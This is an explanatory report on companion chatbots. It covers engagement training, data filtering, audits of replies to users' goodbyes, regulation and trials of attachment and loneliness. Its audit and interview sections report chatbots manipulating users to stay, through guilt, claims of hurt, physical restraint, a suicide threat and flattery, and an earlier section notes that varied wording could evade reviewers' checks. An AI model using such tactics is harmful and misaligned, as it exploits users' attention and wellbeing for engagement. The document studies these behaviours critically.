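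Part of the disagreement is over definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the base model could not show it in any number of attempts. Under a strict reading, almost nothing would qualify, because a language model normally gives every reply some probability. In practice, the answer depends on how many attempts researchers can make. Wu and colleagues calculate that a model that fails 8,192 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.037%. Replies that rare would still occur some 36,000 times a day in an app that sends 100 million messages daily. Behaviour that seems out of reach in a mathematics experiment could therefore occur daily in a large companion app.

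Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests that the results conflict because some models can already produce whole solutions occasionally at the start, while others know only the separate steps. To compare these starting states, Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. The models then had to carry out two to four operations in a row.

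Models that had practised only the separate operations performed each almost perfectly, but they never completed a chain of them in 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems. Reinforcement learning left two of the three models at zero. The third rose to 48%, apparently because it had already solved six of the 2,000 training problems by chance. When given 100 examples of complete chains, one of the models that had stayed at zero scored 6% before reinforcement learning and 45% after it. With 300 examples, it rose from 75% to 99%.

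Even if a companion chatbot can already flatter, sulk and make up with users, training may not find an order for these behaviours that increases engagement. But a few chance successes may be enough for training to start reinforcing one.

### From mathematics to conversation

None of these experiments rewarded a model for keeping someone company. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) explicitly leaves out rewards that software can't verify, and Nie and colleagues call the effective use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open research question. There are reasons to expect different results in conversation, but they don't all imply the same difference.

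In Qu's task, a chain that goes wrong at the last step gets no reward, whereas an engagement reward comes in degrees, which makes the gradual route easier. But a reward model predicts engagement imperfectly, as Meta found with version 12 of its characters. Unlike a correct proof, a trick can also stop working. One that holds Ruth's attention in January may bore her by March.

Interaction over several turns might also help reinforcement learning go beyond what the base model can do, as Yue and colleagues suggest, and the results in *KARL* lend this some support. A month with Milo is more like a long multi-turn task than a single exam question.

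For the user, though, the debate may matter less than it seems. Pass@k measures whether a model can do something at least once, whereas Ruth's experience depends on how often Milo does it. In the earlier example, complaints of loneliness rose from 0.1% of replies to 96%. Researchers would call that sharpening because the base model already produced such complaints, but for Ruth an occasional oddity would have become Milo's personality. Human writing is full of flattery, jealousy and guilt, so a company can produce a companion that relies on them without its model gaining any new ability.

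A limit set by the base model is also looser than one set by the training data. These studies compare a trained model with its base model, not with the documents the base model learned from. The base model can combine ideas in ways that no document does, so a companion could stay within the base model's range and still do something that no person has described.

Wu and colleagues report another pattern that would make a companion harder to monitor. In some models, training made the choice of individual words more varied while the final answers became more alike. If the same happens in conversation, Milo might phrase every goodbye differently and still try to delay Ruth every time. Meta's annotators always check whether a reply is "templated", meaning that it repeats a pattern or phrase from elsewhere. That check should catch the same plea at the end of every chat, but it could easily miss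 thirty differently worded pleas with the same purpose.

### Removing text before training

If a model learns its tactics from text, a developer could try to remove that text before training. The most thorough test of this approach concerns biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data without material that could be relevant to biological weapons. They made a list of suspicious terms and flagged any document that contained at least two. Their strict version removed everything flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small classifier to keep some harmless flagged documents in the last stage.

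The filtered models had much less knowledge of the removed topics but performed as well as the unfiltered model elsewhere. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, meant to restore that knowledge. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards that developers add after pre-training. They quote an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically leaves a model's underlying abilities in place and adds a thin "wrapper" around them. If that holds for companion chatbots too, a company that trains a model for engagement could unintentionally undo part of its safety training.

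However, when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information into a filtered model's input, the model could still use it. Similarly, when a companion app's memory puts Ruth's own remarks about what comforts or frightens her into the model's input, a filter on pre-training text can't remove them.

Knowledge of how to hold someone's attention is also much harder to filter out of training data than knowledge of viruses. Words like "pathogen" identify technical documents fairly well, but a plea not to leave might contain only the words "stay a bit longer", which also appear in hospital dramas, travel guides and letters from grandparents. A filter broad enough to catch every such passage would remove much of the text a companion chatbot needs to learn to hold a decent conversation.

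The choice of pre-training text does affect what later training can build on. Qu cites two experiments that show this. Zhao and colleagues controlled the mixture of pre-training data and found that reinforcement learning concentrated on patterns the mixture had already established. Gandhi and colleagues found that models without habits such as checking their work and backtracking improved less under the same reinforcement learning, and that additional training on text rich in those habits led to much larger gains. Both experiments concerned reasoning, but a model with little exposure to courtship or persuasion would plausibly be slower to learn either.

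It is also hard to test whether a filter has worked. Some of Qu's models were trained on one of the two operations only inside longer chains. These models almost always failed when asked to perform that operation alone, but used it correctly in some complete solutions. An auditor who asked a filtered companion to write a guilt-inducing message might get nothing useful, even though the same companion might write one halfway through a story.

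### Fiction, role-play and users' own chats

Companion developers often want the text that such a filter would target. Chai fine-tuned its model on novels, and Meta relies heavily on its users' conversations. A model probably learns somewhat different things from novels, user conversations and role-play transcripts.

Romance fiction shows attachment developing over time. A novel may take two people from a first meeting through longing, jealousy and a quarrel to a reconciliation, with the events arranged to keep a reader turning pages. It therefore supplies whole sequences as well as single lines, much like the complete chains that helped Qu's models. However, a novel's reader can't reply. In role-play transcripts, each participant has to respond to the other and give them a reason to continue. Users' own chats match the task most closely, because they show how people respond to this particular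 product and record who kept chatting.

If a developer removed all three, a model would still have plenty to learn from. Even without love stories, it could learn to make people feel guilty for saying goodbye from accounts of parents who sigh when their children hang up or hosts who insist on one more drink, from companies' pleas to customers who try to cancel, or from a psychology textbook's chapter on guilt. Its first attempts might be milder and clumsier, but if they delayed a few users, training could improve on them.

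The filter's effect would then depend on whether the model was limited mainly by the drift penalty or by the difficulty of finding the guilt tactic. Suppose the filter made the tactic a thousand times rarer. Under the drift-penalty formula, the tactic would need only about 6.9β more reward to offset that, or 0.7 points with β at 0.1. The filter would limit search far more, because the tactic would take a thousand times as long to turn up by chance. It should therefore help most in a small app that explores little, and least in a large one that retrains on its own traffic, where every user who responds to an accidental version of the tactic adds an example to the data.

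Filtering users' chats could reduce this feedback, but a person or program has to recognise how a reply influences the user. A filter that looks for begging would miss a message in which Milo wishes Ruth good night and adds that he has thought of something important to tell her.

An experiment could test whether filtering the training data limits the tactic itself or only changes its wording. Researchers would train two models from scratch, one on ordinary data and one on data without romance or role-play, then give both the same engagement reward and the same simulated users. Human judges would label each reply by its likely effect on a person who is trying to leave, whatever its phrasing. If both models learned to delay goodbyes equally often but in different words, the filter would have changed only Milo's vocabulary. If the filtered model took much longer to learn this, or never did,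 the missing text would have constrained it, at least for as long as the company kept its users' chats out of the training data.

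## How companion apps prolong contact

When a user says goodbye, many companion apps give them a reason to stay. The most detailed evidence comes from Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues, who measured how often apps do this and then tested whether it gets people to stay.

### What happens when users say goodbye

In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users announced that they were leaving, more often after long conversations. The researchers then held 200 short conversations on each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing. After four exchanges they sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. The replies came from live products, but researchers rather than attached users sent the 1,200 farewells.

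Two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand, with almost perfect agreement, and found six tactics. A reply could suggest that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something she would miss, imply that leaving hurt the chatbot, press her for an answer, carry on as if she had not said goodbye, or describe physically holding her back. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish never did. The widely reported 37% is the average for the five apps that used these tactics, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the number was much larger than the team had anticipated (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025).

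The team then ran three preregistered experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for fifteen minutes with Jessie, a companion the team had built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. People could then press a prominent button to leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in a hypothetical app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

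| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at something she will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
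| Leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, even without the untested tactic of ignoring the goodbye (3%), because some replies combined tactics.

The often-quoted 14-fold increase is in messages users sent after a chatbot's hint such as "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The baseline is tiny because most people who received a neutral farewell sent nothing more. The hint kept people for about 80 extra seconds.

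The team also asked people how they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped to explain why the hint kept them chatting. After every tactic, angrier people sent more messages and wrote more words but did not stay longer, apparently because they wrote a quick protest and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra use. Guilt might matter more to someone who has used a companion for months than to someone who has chatted with Jessie for only fifteen minutes.

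People's ratings of curiosity and enjoyment were strongly correlated, so this kind of analysis can't cleanly separate the two. The remaining experiment, with 1,160 people, gives firmer evidence because it compared only the hint and the neutral farewell. After a fifteen-minute chat, the hint raised average curiosity from 52 to 68 out of 100 but left enjoyment at about 57. The hint worked equally well after a five-minute chat.

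Much of the extra use came from people trying to leave. The team read 250 conversations in which someone had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about 75% of them the person repeated that they were going, and in 43% they replied politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot. In their 2023 work, Chai's researchers counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages. By that measure, Jessie's reply would count as engaging if the user asked what she wanted to say and then said goodbye again.

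The blunter tactics could drive customers away. Restraint and claims of hurt made people much more inclined to quit, warn others and think the company deserved to be sued. The hint had no such effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. These are stated intentions about an imaginary app, and real users might react differently. If they react similarly, a company that tracks complaints and cancellations would tend to remove the blunt tactics and keep the hint.

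### Rewards, reminders and arguments

Other features influence users before they try to leave or after they have left. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues followed a fixed script in each of their five apps, from first opening the app to buying a subscription, and two researchers independently annotated most of each recording. They counted 276 dark patterns, which are interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. Many of these concerned payment, but others encouraged frequent use. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day and used levels to track the user's relationship with a character. Linky and Paradot also rewarded users for turning on notifications. Linky then sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive.

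The researchers also told each character they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character asked them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. Replika's and Linky's characters asked why. HiWaifu's tried mildly to make them feel guilty, then walked away, while Paradot produced only a picture of its character with a blank expression. The test used one message per app, so it shows that such replies occur in ordinary use but not how often.

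Chen and Hiniker studied longer relationships by interviewing 16 people who had dated an AI companion as young adults, on services including Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. The researchers grouped recurring behaviours into themes. They recruited on social media, partly among people who had posted about their relationships, so the study can't show how common any behaviour is.

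One man told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he ended up asking about its worries. A woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, however often she said yes. Another woman's AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued, and making up with him used up her free messages, so she had to pay to continue. A third woman tried to break up with a character, who then threatened suicide. Another user had created him, basing him on a mentally ill character from a book.

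### Support or a reason to stay

Prolonging a conversation isn't always a fault. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that a chatbot may ask a distressed user too few questions. The team analysed about 47,000 messages from users and chatbots. Users donated 47 conversations with Replika and 98 with Character.AI. Another 386 came from a study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model.

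A Google model sorted users' messages into five categories, such as distress or a request for help, and the chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice or a follow-up question. Its labels matched those of two human coders about as closely as the coders' labels matched each other. The team then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, to estimate how likely each kind of reply was in each situation.

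When users described internal distress, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to give advice, and Replika was 22 points more likely than Character.AI to ask a follow-up question. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1's probability of asking a follow-up question in these situations fell by about 8 points a week, while it increasingly set boundaries or referred people elsewhere. The comparison between products is weaker evidence than the comparison over time, because the products' conversations came from different studies and different kinds of users.

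Chu and colleagues treat the decline in questions as a loss of support, whereas Chen and Hiniker list constant follow-up questions among the ways companions coax people to continue. *EmoHarbor* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, counts it as a failure when a simulated user ends the conversation early. Context could settle many of these cases. If Ruth says she has had a horrible day, it is kind to ask what happened, but the same question makes it harder for her to leave if she has just said she needs to sleep. An audit that counts questions without recording whether the user was trying to leave would not distinguish these two situations.

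A more recent benchmark, *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), tested 28 chatbots with a simulated user trained on real conversations. The simulated user reveals more when replies show understanding and withdraws when they judge, lecture or rush her. AI judges from three companies scored the chatbots on ten skills, and the rankings were highly reproducible in both Chinese and English. Role-play models ranked near the bottom, and the most common failing was warmth without substance. In one example, a woman afraid of marriage withdraws after the warmest reply, which tells her that her fear is normal and she will be happy. The results suggest that a companion's warmth is poor evidence of how well it supports people, but the benchmark can't measure attempts to prolong contact because every conversation lasts twenty turns.

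### Where the behaviour comes from

An audit records what an app does but not why it does it. If Milo answers Ruth's goodbye with "You're leaving already?", the reply has at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

The first is engagement training, which some companies have documented. If companies had trained mainly on messages sent after a goodbye, the hint should be the most common tactic, because it produced by far the most messages. But it accounted for only 16% of manipulative replies in the audited apps, and the two tactics that produced the fewest messages appeared most often.

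The differences between apps also do not match what is known about their training. Chai, which has described selecting replies by predicted engagement, had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics. Talkie, whose developer MiniMax relied heavily on A/B tests of usage until mid-2024, had one of the highest. This is weak evidence against the training explanation, because both companies may have changed their methods and a reward for return visits could favour different tactics from a reward for messages.

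A character's written description could also make it resist goodbyes. A model told to play a jealous boyfriend will probably object when the user leaves, and the suicide threat came from a character with a disturbing source. On apps with user-made characters, those that resist goodbyes may become popular if they hold people's attention, even without any training for that behaviour. They may then turn up more often in an audit like the one by De Freitas's team, which picked popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot also reward users whose characters become popular.

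The third explanation is that models imitate human writing, which contains many reluctant goodbyes. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) suggests that human-like behaviour may be inherent in models trained on human communication. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) found related behaviour in general-purpose models. Four models, including Claude-4 and Gemma-3, answered 368 emotionally relevant prompts, and their replies reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. A model evidently doesn't have to be part of a companion app to invite a bond. But developers had already trained these models to produce replies people like, so the result doesn't separate the effect of imitation from the effect of that training.

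Finally, someone may have designed the behaviour. Daily rewards and relationship levels were clearly designed, since they are part of the app's software. The best evidence that responses to goodbyes were designed would be a company's instructions to the model or its internal documents. Flourish's record shows that a company can avoid the tactics, but it doesn't show whether Flourish used training, instructions or a filter to do so.

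Comparing a model's replies before and after engagement training would also help here, if the company tested each version with both the usual character description and a neutral one. Pleas that appear only with the usual description would suggest that the description causes them, while pleas that appear only after engagement training would suggest that the training does. If they appear even in the earlier model with a neutral description, they more likely come from imitation or a previous training step. If none of the four combinations produces pleas but the app does, the app's software is probably adding them.

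The causes can also work together. A model may learn an occasional plea from novels, a designer may write a description that makes such pleas frequent, and an A/B test may lead the company to keep it. Outsiders can replace the description on some apps, but they usually can't get the earlier model. Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't solve this problem because, as Chu and colleagues make clear, the reward it infers may not be the one the company used.

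Even proof that training caused these replies would not show that the training had changed what users want. Jessie's hint makes users want to hear what she was about to say, but that want may disappear as soon as she says it. De Freitas's experiments did not measure whether people wanted to talk to her the next day.

### Rules on companion design

Karpas (2026) reports in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* that lawmakers in nearly every US state have introduced chatbot safety bills in the past two years, hundreds in all, and that most of these bills focus on reminding users that they are talking to a machine. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that nearly all users already know this, and that knowing it doesn't stop them from responding socially.

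California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to warn that companions may not suit some minors. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also say that the companion is a chatbot and recommend a break every three hours. The law also requires a protocol for suicidal users, but it lacks the stronger limits on manipulative engagement that Washington and Oregon have adopted (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026). New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires reminders that the companion isn't human and a protocol for users at risk of self-harm. Neither California's law nor New York's directly prevents a companion from pleading with an adult to stay.

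Washington's and Oregon's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington's law directly restricts techniques that draw users into an emotional relationship with a chatbot or prolong one, but only for minors. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* (2026) lists excessive praise, imitating a romantic partner and prompting a minor to return for companionship among these techniques. A summary by the bill tracker BillTrack50 adds simulated distress, and IAPP's *A View from DC* adds asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Claims that leaving hurts the chatbot would fit this list well. The hint fits less obviously, though it might fall under the general restriction. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) notes that the law also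 excludes general virtual assistants, so it may not cover assistants such as ChatGPT, like California's and New York's laws.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they monitor harm to children. The orders were part of an inquiry and created no new rules.

China's measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and providers that don't comply face liability (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). The measures cover services that simulate a personality and sustain emotional interaction, but exempt ordinary customer service (Just Security, 2026). Emotional dependency is among the risks that led to them (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion*, 2026). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the December 2025 draft went further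 than disclosure. It required emotional companions to stop as soon as the user asked and forbade any hurdle to leaving, which would rule out all six goodbye tactics. It also required providers to assess users' dependence and intervene in extreme cases.

The European Union has no law specific to companion chatbots, but its AI Act requires providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI system. The Act also bans purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Rauh and colleagues ask whether the dark patterns they found could fall under this ban, and want the planned Digital Fairness Act to strengthen consumer protection for companion users. A regulator would struggle to prove that a single goodbye prolonged by 80 seconds causes significant harm, but would have a better case if it could show the effects of months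 of such goodbyes.

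## How repeated use changes what people want

A plea that keeps Ruth chatting for another minute may have no effect on what she wants the next day. To learn whether companions change what people want, researchers have to follow the same people for weeks or months and compare them with people who had a different chatbot or none. Ruth might come to want Milo in particular, AI companionship in general, or different things from the people in her life. Randomised trials provide fairly good evidence on attachment to a particular chatbot and some evidence on the desire for AI companionship in general. Few trials have examined what users want from other people, and the evidence on romantic and sexual desires comes mostly from interviews and online posts.

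### Setting the dose

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports the most informative trials, which Hannah Rose Kirk, Henry Davidson and colleagues ran at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship while changing as little else as possible. Written instructions are poorly suited to this because models interpret them differently and users can talk a model out of following them.

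The team used a steering vector instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. If h stands for the activations and v for the vector, the model carries on with

h + λv

where λ sets the dose. To find v, the team had language models write thousands of examples with two possible replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They then adjusted v until adding it made the first reply more likely and subtracting it made the second more likely. The rest of the model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, stayed as it was.

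The trials used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The model is cold and formal at −1, behaves normally at 0, and is at its warmest and most sociable at 1. In a calibration study with 297 people, ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily with the dose, and the replies stayed coherent. The dose was also hard to override. When simulated users asked for a change of style halfway through a conversation, steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that followed written instructions.

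Increasing the vector's dose from −1.5 to 1.5 also raised the model's score on tests of sycophancy from 37% to 89%, so some of the effects that the trials attribute to friendliness may be effects of flattery.

The main trial recruited 2,028 UK adults to match the census on age, gender and race. Each signed up to talk to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomised whether people discussed emotional subjects or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. By the last day, 1,820 were still taking part. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered another survey about a month later.

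Each study randomly assigned the dose, the subject and the memory condition, but people were not randomly assigned to a study. Comparisons between a month of use and a single session are therefore weaker evidence than comparisons within a study, even though both groups came from the same pool of volunteers.

### Wanting a particular chatbot

The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot (at either positive dose) with people who used a relationship-avoiding one (at either negative dose). All scales run from 0 to 100.

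| What participants rated | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was, whole month | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it, including wishing to talk between sessions | +2.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
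| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The friendlier chatbots lost most of their lead in engagement over the month. Engagement fell by 0.17 points per session with the friendlier chatbots and rose by 0.19 with the reserved ones, which narrowed the gap by about seven points over twenty sessions. Sadness at the end of the week, which the team used as its main measure of wanting, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and somewhat faster among people using the friendlier chatbots.

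Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a divergence between how much people like using the chatbot and how much they want to use it. The pattern doesn't look much like a maturing friendship, a more benign explanation they considered because excitement also fades in good human relationships while attachment deepens. Participants felt less understood as the weeks passed, and the decline was steeper with the friendlier chatbots.

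The measure of wanting is open to question, however. Participants rated their agreement with a statement that they felt sad the week's conversations were finished, and most of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. People can be sad to leave a summer job without wanting to go back to it. The researchers also paid participants to have the conversations, so the study couldn't show who would have opened the app unprompted.

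A test at the end of the trial measured behaviour more directly. Participants could finish immediately or stay to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high as after a single session, but that comparison was not randomised. Within the month-long trial, goodbyes were most common with the moderately friendly chatbot. They were also common with the coldest one, so the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups didn't differ overall. Some participants may have stayed out of politeness.

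Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship were all highest at a dose of 0.5 and lower with the most intense version. A company that trained a chatbot on reactions like these would therefore probably produce a moderately warm companion that might not alarm users or auditors. The team estimates that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about 0.3.

Participants varied widely around these averages. Kirk's team estimated whether each person's liking for the chatbot and wanting of it, measured by sadness at separation, were rising or falling. Both rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, a pattern the team regards as a sign of dependency forming.

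That 23% includes people who talked to the coldest chatbots. A tiny rise in sadness also counts the same as a large one, and the approaching end of the trial raised average sadness in every group. The difference between groups is more informative because they all faced the same ending. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one extra person showed the pattern. The effect was larger when the relationship-seeking chatbot also discussed emotional subjects, as a companion would, with one extra case for every 11 people compared with debating policy with a relationship-avoiding chatbot.

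Participants easily noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, but its memory had no clear effect on how much they liked it or on their psychosocial health. Memory did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend. The effects may have been weak because friendliness itself makes people feel known. Even when the chatbots had no memory, participants thought the relationship-seeking ones remembered more about them than the relationship-avoiding ones did.

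A Google DeepMind trial, reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), provides similar evidence. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, another group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third group's received neither. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, at about the same rate in all three groups. The chatbot that received summaries seemed to draw out more personal details, although its users did not report confiding more.

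In a pilot, the DeepMind model sometimes heightened the emotion of a conversation, so the team instructed it not to. A companion app might not give its model that instruction. Neither trial lasted long enough to show how a year of shared memories would affect users.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group reported spending less time with AI than the one-day group, but usage records, which about half the participants shared, showed no significant difference. Neither measure showed the rebound one might expect if the break had left people craving the chatbot.

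This is only weak reassurance about companion chatbots. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and everyone had to be willing to stop using it for $40 a week, an offer the most attached users would probably have refused.

### Wanting AI companionship in general

After a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot, people also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in general in future than people who had talked to a relationship-avoiding one, adjusting for their answers before the trial. Talking about emotional subjects instead of policy added 7.5 points. In the single-session study, neither the dose nor the subject made a clear difference a month later, so one conversation does not seem to be enough to have these effects.

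The 5.8-point difference could be because the friendly chatbots made people keener, the cold ones put them off, or both. A randomly assigned group with no chatbot would have shown which. The single-session study is the nearest substitute, and its participants ended up less interested in AI companionship than those who had chatted for a month. But that study didn't measure their intentions beforehand, and people who agree to chat with an AI every weekday may be keener from the start.

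People who felt sadder when conversations ended also expressed a stronger intention to seek AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this could create a cycle in which use increases demand, though they describe the link as an association. Someone who enjoys AI companionship anyway would probably score highly on both questions.

People don't always do what they say they intend to do. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and heard from 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and confided in them more. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number whose description of the relationship involved companionship rose from 173 to 217.

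This could mean that the want grows with use, and Zhang and colleagues describe the different forms of engagement as reinforcing one another. It could equally reflect something stable about the person, such as a love of role-play or a shortage of friends, that affects their answers to both surveys. Almost two-thirds of the participants also didn't reply to the second survey, and about a quarter of those who did had stopped using Character.AI.

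Attitudes can change faster than habits. After five days in the DeepMind trial, participants in every group were more willing to accept that people might seek friendship or care from a chatbot, or share intimate information with one. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the change may be due to the conversations, to answering the same questions twice, or to both. Participants may also approve of other people using chatbots in these ways without wanting to do so themselves.

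### Loneliness and the direction of cause

Surveys of existing users can include people who have had a companion for years and are deeply attached to it, whom trials rarely reach, but their results are harder to interpret. Suppose Ruth installed Milo, a companion chatbot, just after a break-up. She would already have been lonelier than most people, and a researcher comparing users with non-users would wrongly blame Milo for the difference, which is really due to selection. Her loneliness might also lead her to chat for longer, whereas a critic of companions might assume that chatting longer made her lonelier. And if a researcher asks her about both her loneliness and her use on a bad day, her mood may affect both answers.

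All three problems affect research on companions. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) analysed Replika users' Reddit posts and interviews with 18 people who used AI companions. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Replika users wrote increasingly about their relationships, and their posts contained more signals of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. The university describes this as one of the first causal, long-term studies of its kind. But the interviewees often said they had turned to a companion during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown, and any of these could make a person's posts darker. Comparison groups reduce this problem only if their members were going through similar difficulties.

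*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), published in Nature Human Behaviour, is an earlier study of 1,131 Character.AI users by the Stanford group that ran the 12-month follow-up. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and people who used them this way reported lower wellbeing. Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the study, told Stanford University (2026) that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". She may be right, but a survey at one point in time can't show whether the companionship use or the lower wellbeing came first.

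The 12-month follow-up also linked continued use to lower wellbeing, mostly through less time with people in person. The associations were small. More importantly, the second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time. Someone whose friends moved away during the year would have seen fewer people, felt worse and perhaps used the chatbot more, even if it had no effect on her.

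Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn went further towards separating cause from effect in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year to examine whether changes in chatbot use came before or after changes in loneliness. The answer depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

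Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn said it was intuitive that lonelier people turn to AI, but more surprising that using it might make them lonelier. Both effects could occur in the same person.

Trials avoid the problem of selection, and several suggest that a companion can make people feel better for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. The related-work section of *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that encourage attachment, cites two more studies with similar results. A preregistered study by Li, Folk and colleagues compared a chatbot with a human peer over a longer period and found that the human peer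 was better for loneliness, according to the title of beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

Lasting benefits are harder to find. In Kirk's trial, the friendlier chatbots improved people's mood after each conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. By the end, they had made no discernible difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and connection to others). Participants who discussed emotional subjects finished with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. A comparison with the single-session study suggests that discussing policy did people some good and discussing emotional subjects had no effect, though this comparison was again not randomised.

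*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of similar length by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers followed close to 1,000 people for 28 days under different settings, such as voice or text and different kinds of conversation, and tracked outcomes including loneliness, time with other people and emotional dependence. They found that the effect of voice conversations on wellbeing varied with people's emotional state at the start and with how long they used ChatGPT in total. The trial did not assign people an amount of use, so those who talked to ChatGPT most may have been struggling already.

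In Zhao's experiment, two weeks without AI assistants reduced loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation compared with one day without them. The difference remained two weeks later among those who answered the follow-up. Wider measures of wellbeing did not change. One weakness is that 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, though the team reported similar results after adjusting for this.

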